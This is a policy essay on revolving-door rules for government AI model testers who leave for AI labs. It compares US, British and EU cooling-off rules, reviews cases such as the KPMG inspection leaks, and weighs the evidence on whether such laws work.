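Hogarth's published agreement lets anyone check which AI companies he had to leave. It doesn't name the investments he declared that officials judged to be outside AISI's scope, so readers have to trust that judgement. The department published the agreement under a code written for board members of public bodies, not for engineers. In the EU, the Commission publishes declarations of interests for its scientific panel, and officials at the AI Office must report conflicts of interest to their employer under the Staff Regulations.

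A recusal at CAISI may leave no written record, because federal staff can recuse themselves by telling whoever assigns their work and then not taking part. They need a written statement only in some cases, such as when an ethics official asks for one. Waivers, which let staff work despite a conflict, must be in writing, and agencies have to release them on request. The public can therefore find out about waivers more easily than about recusals.

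All three bodies could publish a short note with each test, stating how many testers had worked for the lab in the past few years and whether any of them owned shares in it or a rival. The note wouldn't need names, although the lab could probably guess who they were if the team was small.

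## Cooling-off periods for staff who leave

Recusal and share sales deal with conflicts of interest while a tester works for the government. A cooling-off period applies after the tester leaves, and restricts which jobs they may take or which contacts they may make. A contact ban lets a former official join a company straight away but stops them from lobbying former colleagues for it, while an employment ban stops them from working for the company until the period ends.

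Most existing rules restrict contacts, because lawmakers mainly worried about people who sell their connections. A lab that hires a model tester probably cares more about what the tester knows, and contact bans do little to stop the tester from sharing it.

### American limits on contacts

The main American rule is section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes certain contacts with the government a crime. It applies to everyone who leaves the executive branch, however junior. If they worked "personally and substantially" on a matter involving particular parties, such as a contract or an investigation, they may never try to influence the government about it on someone else's behalf. For two years after they leave, the same ban covers matters that were pending under their official responsibility in their last year of government service, even if they did no work on them. This two-year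 rule mainly affects managers.

Senior staff are also barred for one year from approaching their old agency on behalf of anyone who wants it to act, even on a matter that arose after they left. For most staff, whether they count as senior depends on basic pay. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) puts the threshold at $172,400 in 2021, excluding bonuses and the supplement for expensive cities.

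Because of that exclusion, the one-year ban probably misses nearly all of CAISSI's engineers. An engineer in Washington who earns close to the $197,200 maximum has basic pay of only about $147,200. If Congress gave the centre a pay exemption so that it could attract senior researchers from labs with basic pay of $300,000, those recruits would fall under the ban. The ban shouldn't put many of them off, since they could still join a lab the day after leaving. If it does make a category of well-paid posts too hard to fill, the Office of Government Ethics can waive it for the whole category.

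Section 207 doesn't stop former officials from advising a company behind the scenes. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a senior SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. For a year she may not write to the SEC on a client's behalf or sit in on a meeting with its staff, but she may advise colleagues who do. A former CAISI tester could similarly help a lab prepare its answers to the centre's questions.

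The law also lets former staff give an agency scientific or technological information, under procedures the agency accepts. This exception is sensible for AI because a former tester may be the best person at a lab to explain a strange result to the government. But it covers only communications made solely to provide such information, and it may be hard to explain a result without also arguing that it is harmless.

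Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic shows how little the law delays a change of employer. As CAISI's first director, Kelly oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* dates her arrival at Anthropic to March 2025, the month after she left CAISI. She became Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, a job that involves making sure AI benefits everyone, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

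Kelly is permanently barred from representing Anthropic to the federal government over the testing agreement, if it counts as a matter involving particular parties, as a contract normally would. If her basic pay was above the threshold, she also could not approach her old agency on the company's behalf until February 2026. Nothing in these reports suggests that she broke either rule, and her new job doesn't sound like lobbying. The law allows her to tell Anthropic how the institute thinks about testing, as long as she doesn't reveal anything confidential.

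### The one-year ban on senior bank examiners

Congress has gone further for some bank examiners. In 2004 it banned them from working for a bank they had recently overseen, after the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington had taken a job there. By 2004 Riggs was at the centre of a money-laundering scandal.

The ban covers examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for a particular bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For a year after leaving, they may not accept pay from the bank or its parent company as an employee, director or consultant. The regulator can waive the ban in individual cases. If someone breaks it, the regulator can have them removed from the bank and seek a fine of up to $250,000.

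The ban leaves most jobs open to examiners. A specialist who spends a few weeks checking a bank's loans can join that bank immediately, and even the lead examiner can join a competitor. The same ban for AI auditors would cover whoever managed a government's relationship with one lab, but few of the engineers who test models for several labs.

### Britain's Business Appointment Rules

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require ministers and many civil servants to ask for approval before they accept outside work, and allow the government to delay a new job. They apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave. More junior officials usually have to follow them for one year, and need approval only if there is a reason for concern, such as official dealings with the new employer or access to its competitors' secrets. Both concerns would normally apply to a government model tester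 who joined a lab.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) considered cases involving ministers and the most senior officials until the government abolished it in October 2025. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those of the officials. Departments still decide for everyone else, so the change made little difference to ordinary testers. For AISI's staff, the decision should pass from DSIT to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for the institute.

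The advice on Rishi Sunak's job as a senior adviser to Anthropic was among ACOBA's last. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. He could not lobby the British government for the company, advise it on government contracts or initiate contact with the government on its behalf. ACOBA thought any such contact would inevitably look like lobbying. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would handle its dealings with the government, and Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

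These limits ran for two years from Sunak's last day as prime minister in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026, less than a year after he got permission to take the job. Only the ban on using privileged information has no end date. ACOBA defined privileged information as official information that he had because of his office and that the government had not made public.

For 2025, DSIT published decisions about six former civil servants. Two joined Anthropic, and a third joined Nscale, which builds AI data centres.

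| Former job at DSIT | New employer | Main limits after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic, external affairs | No engagement with the government for three months; no lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year |
| Head of AI engineering | Anthropic, technical staff | No use of privileged information |
| Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Nscale, chief strategy officer | No lobbying for a year |
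| Deputy director, strategic engagement | One Small Thing, a charity | No lobbying for two years |

All four had to avoid using privileged information. The remaining two officials went to a universities' association and into self-employment.

James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left the civil service on 1 December and started at Anthropic the next day. Daisy McGregor, who had worked on international policy, started there 18 days after leaving. DSIT gave a longer lobbying ban to someone who became head of communications at a charity than to anyone who joined an AI company. Engineers seldom lobby, so a lobbying ban would have made little difference to Lowe, but without one, the only restriction on him after he left was a promise about information.

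McGregor's conditions also contain a large exception. She could work on every aspect of the cooperation agreement that the government and Anthropic signed in February 2025, the month she left. That agreement covers joint research with AISI. She could also work with the government wherever its interests and Anthropic's were "aligned", but the published conditions don't specify who decides that.

None of the six job titles mentions AISI. Departments generally publish decisions only about senior staff, so this is weak evidence that none of AISI's technical staff joined a lab in 2025.

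### Notice and case lists in the EU

The EU's rules give an employer the most power to refuse a move. Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires staff to tell their institution about any job they want to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and conflicts with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. For a year after leaving, senior staff normally may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they were responsible for.

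The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026) sets out the Commission's procedure, which would apply to the AI Office. A departing official should apply for consent at least 30 working days before the new job starts. The personnel department asks the official's managers what the official worked on and whether the job would cause a conflict. It then consults the Commission's lawyers and a joint committee that includes staff representatives. An official who faces a refusal or restrictions can comment before the final decision. If the Commission misses its 30-day deadline, that legally counts as consent.

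A case from the European Commission's competition department shows how restrictions on departing staff can work when officials take them seriously. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* describes a manager who declared a possible conflict of interest involving a law firm in July 2021, before formally asking to join it. The department took the manager off cases that involved the firm or its clients. It later approved the move and supplied a list of all the cases the manager had been responsible for. Those cases, and any directly related to them, remain permanently off limits to the manager.

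In July 2024 the former manager moved again, to a multinational company. The two-year notice period had ended, so the Commission did not have to approve the second job, but the permanent ban still applied. When the manager asked about a case that wasn't on the list, the Commission decided it was too closely related to the earlier work.

A similar list would suit the AI Office well. A tester could follow a list of models and investigations more easily than a vague instruction like "Do not work on related matters". The list would need some care, since it could reveal a confidential investigation to the tester's new employer.

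The Ombudsman's broader inquiry, which closed in April 2026, found less consistent practice elsewhere. It covered 15 EU agencies, though not the Commission, and inspected 54 files from nine of them. Agencies refused one of the 34 new jobs that former staff had told them about. In that case, the person wanted to join one of the agency's contractors, which might have cast doubt on the contract. Another agency made a staff member wait until ten months after they had last seen sensitive information.

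One refusal in 34 does not establish that the agencies were too soft, because only about half the jobs were in the private sector, many others were elsewhere in government, and people may not apply for a job they expect their agency to forbid. The lack of follow-up is more worrying, since only four of the 15 agencies had any rules for checking whether former staff kept to their conditions. The European Food Safety Authority, which has one of the better systems, searches online for former senior staff once a year and sends them reminders every six months. The searches could reveal an undeclared job, but not what someone tells a new colleague.

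### A tester who joins the lab they tested last month

Suppose a mid-level engineer spends October testing Lab A's unreleased model for a government and resigns in November to join Lab A. Earlier in the year the engineer also tested a Lab B model. The engineer has never managed anyone or dealt with ministers.

| Rules | Could the engineer start at once? | Main restriction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
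| US federal staff | Yes | No lobbying of the government about the test | Advice to colleagues inside the lab |
| US bank examiners, if the same rule covered AI | Yes, unless the engineer led the oversight of Lab A | A year's wait for whoever led it | Most engineers, and all moves to rival labs |
| Britain | Probably, once the department approves | No use of privileged information | Little way to detect a breach |
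| European Commission | No, unless the Commission approves quickly | Possible refusal, plus limits on related work | Later jobs, and private conversations |

If the engineer was already discussing the job in October, American law required the engineer to withdraw from the test. Otherwise the American rules barely affect this move. British officials could make the engineer wait before starting the job, but Lowe's case suggests they might not do so for an engineer. The Commission would have the strongest grounds to object, because it can fine Lab A and the engineer's work might be evidence in an investigation.

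An engineer who tested Lab A's model for the government poses different risks by joining Lab A than by joining Lab B. Lab A already knows its own secrets, but it would want to know which unpublished tasks the government uses and where the testers thought their own methods were weak. At Lab B, the engineer could also reveal what Lab A is about to release. An employment ban that covers only the last lab tested would keep the engineer from taking knowledge of the tests to Lab A, but Lab B could still hire the engineer and learn Lab A's secrets.

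### KPMG and the confidential inspection lists

A case from auditing shows how staff who leave a regulator can take inside information to a firm it oversees. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board keeps secret which of a firm's audits it will inspect, so that the firm can't prepare. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired staff from the board, and they passed on the board's confidential plans for which KPMG audits to inspect.

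The SEC alleged that an inspector who was still at the board, and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked further plans in 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff used them to recheck the paperwork for completed audits so that the inspectors would find fewer faults. KPMG reported the leak in 2017 after a partner raised the alarm. In 2019 it admitted the facts and paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating by staff on training exams.

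The former inspectors were valuable to KPMG mainly for what they knew. A ban on lobbying the board would not have stopped them from telling their new colleagues about its plans. After a year's wait, the 2015 list would have been nearly worthless, since the board chooses new audits to inspect every year. But no cooling-off period could have prevented a leak by someone who still worked at the board.

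If a lab trained its model to pass leaked test tasks, the model might still be dangerous on similar ones. Such training would be harder to spot than altered paperwork, because labs often retrain their models for legitimate reasons.

A public body can reduce the damage when testers leave for a lab without restricting anyone's career. It can remove testers' access to unpublished tasks once they begin job talks with a lab, and replace the tasks they have seen. It could also write two sets of equally difficult tasks and let each tester see only one. Suppose the next model from a tester's new lab behaves safely on 95 percent of the tasks the tester had seen but only 70 percent of those in the other set. The gap would justify investigating a possible leak, though it wouldn't prove one, and the unseen set would still give a useful result. The weakness of this approach is that writing good tasks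 requires the same scarce specialists.

### Do the rules change officials' behaviour?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied how officials responded to the one-year contact ban, whereas earlier studies of leniency compared officials who later joined industry with those who didn't. They used federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and reasoned that officials who wanted to keep the option of joining industry would try to stay just below the pay level that triggers the ban.

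At 33 agencies, including several financial regulators, unusually many staff earned just below the pay threshold for the cooling-off ban. An estimated 49 percent of staff at those agencies accepted about $6,400 a year less to stay under it. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and the cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended, which suggests that the ban caused it. People just below the threshold were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same pattern among congressional staff after a 2007 law created a similar pay threshold for them.

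This is strong evidence that some officials value future jobs enough to give up pay for them. It also shows a flaw in salary-based rules, since the people most interested in leaving can avoid them by turning down a raise. A rule for AI testers should depend on what they have worked on or seen.

The evidence that these officials were lenient is weaker. Agencies with a cluster issued fewer rules, and their rules required less paperwork, but these agencies differ from others in many ways and a light rule can be a good one. The SEC again offers a better test. After the ban took effect there, lawyers paid above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the freedom to contact the agency for a future employer had made them less active. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by deHaan and colleagues that lawyers who left for firms defending many SEC cases had been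 tougher than average. A contact ban reduces what a law firm will pay for connections but not for skill, so it may have given lawyers more reason to prove themselves in court.

The evidence from electricity regulation is less encouraging. American states passed laws at different times restricting the jobs utility regulators could take after leaving, so Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, could compare electricity prices as the laws spread. If regulators had been favouring power companies in the hope of jobs, the laws should have lowered prices. Prices for industrial customers did fall, but only temporarily, and Law and Long concluded that the laws "do not do much" to prices. Price is a crude measure of regulators' honesty, since fuel costs and the weather also affect it.

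Restrictions on officials who issue local government bonds seem to have worked better. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Brancaccio and Kang, who found that bonds became simpler after states restricted which jobs these officials could take after leaving. The banks that sell the bonds can profit from complexity, so this change is consistent with the banks having less influence.

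### Do they deter recruits?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to predict the effects of other rules. Extending the contact ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of staff by 0.13 percent. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and the supply of staff by 0.2 percent. These effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the pay threshold.

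The study's exact figures are not very reliable. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a version presented six months earlier found clusters at 13 agencies, not 33, and put the share of staff who responded at 32 percent. In that version, doubling the ban reduced leniency by 2 percent, four times the later estimate. Both versions predict a very small effect on recruitment, but that prediction is for a contact ban on well-paid staff across the whole federal government. We can't infer from it how an employment ban would affect a few hundred engineers with offers from labs.

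Fisman and colleagues measured recruitment directly in a different profession, state legislators. They compared American states before and after they restricted lobbying by former legislators, using elections from 1968 to 2022. As intended, the share of legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from a base of 6.1 percent. But the number of new candidates per race also fell by 0.14 from an average of 0.92, or about 15 percent, even though only about one legislator in eight later becomes a lobbyist.

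A politician's career differs greatly from a tester's, and running for office has many other drawbacks. But the share of AI testers who might want a lab job later is probably well above one in eight, so a ban on those jobs could deter a larger proportion of them.

The laws also changed who ran. Moderates and independents dropped out more than candidates with strong ideological views, who presumably cared less about money. A strict ban on lab jobs could similarly leave a testing body with a larger share of people who already think AI is extremely dangerous. They may be right, and they may be excellent testers, but labs and ministers would find it easier to dismiss their findings.

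Researchers disagree about how cooling-off periods affect the quality of recruits. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with restrictions had less expertise and served shorter terms. They compared different states, so the laws may not be the cause. Fisman and colleagues got mixed results on legislators' education, and found that incumbents became more likely to stay. They also cite a study of Italian local politicians in which restrictions raised the politicians' level of education. A testing body would welcome longer service, but the evidence is too contradictory to conclude that a cooling-off period would lead to it.

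### Short paid waits, joint decisions and exit data

Paying people during a cooling-off period makes it fairer, but the length matters more than the pay. Suppose a tester on AISI's top salary, about $196,000, could earn $1 million a year at a lab. Waiting a year unpaid would cost the tester $1 million, and waiting a year on the old salary would still cost $804,000. Waiting three months on the old salary would cost $201,000, which many people would accept for an interesting job.

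The government can also afford three months. If ten testers a year left AISI for labs, and each cost £127,851 a year in salary and pension contributions, paying them all for three months would cost about £320,000, roughly half a percent of the institute's budget. AISI could save some of this money by moving people onto harmless work, such as testing openly available models, as soon as they give notice.

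The wait should ideally depend on when the tester's information goes out of date. The EU agency that imposed a ten-month ban did roughly this by counting from the person's last access to secrets. A tester who knows about one unreleased model might wait until its release, with a fixed maximum in case the lab delays it. Someone who helped design next year's tests could have to wait longer, or the body could replace the tests. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, favour conditional restrictions over a complete ban because skilled regulators can still take good jobs in industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog also recommends varying the limits by agency and by the person's new role.

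Senior officials such as Kelly and Sunak have more influence over former colleagues, so it makes sense to ban them from contacting those colleagues for longer. A contact ban lets them start a new job immediately, but it protects less information than a compulsory wait, which campaigners demanded after Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic.

A cooling-off period can't undo a lenient report that a tester wrote before leaving. To guard against such reports, the body could require at least two people to approve each important judgement, including one who has no plans to join a lab. When someone leaves for a lab, a colleague could also recheck their last few months of work. Neither measure needs a new law or restricts anyone's next job. Joint approval would not have prevented the KPMG leaks, so the body would still need controls on information.

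Governments could also publish much better figures on where testers go. An annual table could show how many left, how many joined each lab, how recently they had tested that lab's models before moving, and what conditions applied. AISI could publish totals without naming junior staff. The European Banking Authority already publishes its main decisions about former senior staff soon after making them.

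Campaigners currently collect some of the missing data on these moves. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists people who moved from the Biden administration into the AI industry, and the group counts more than 100 former senior officials. It wants a future Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of AI policy jobs, so it has an interest in a long list. The count also can't show whether the moves are unusual, because it doesn't include officials who went elsewhere. Only the employers of AI testers have full figures on the testers' moves.
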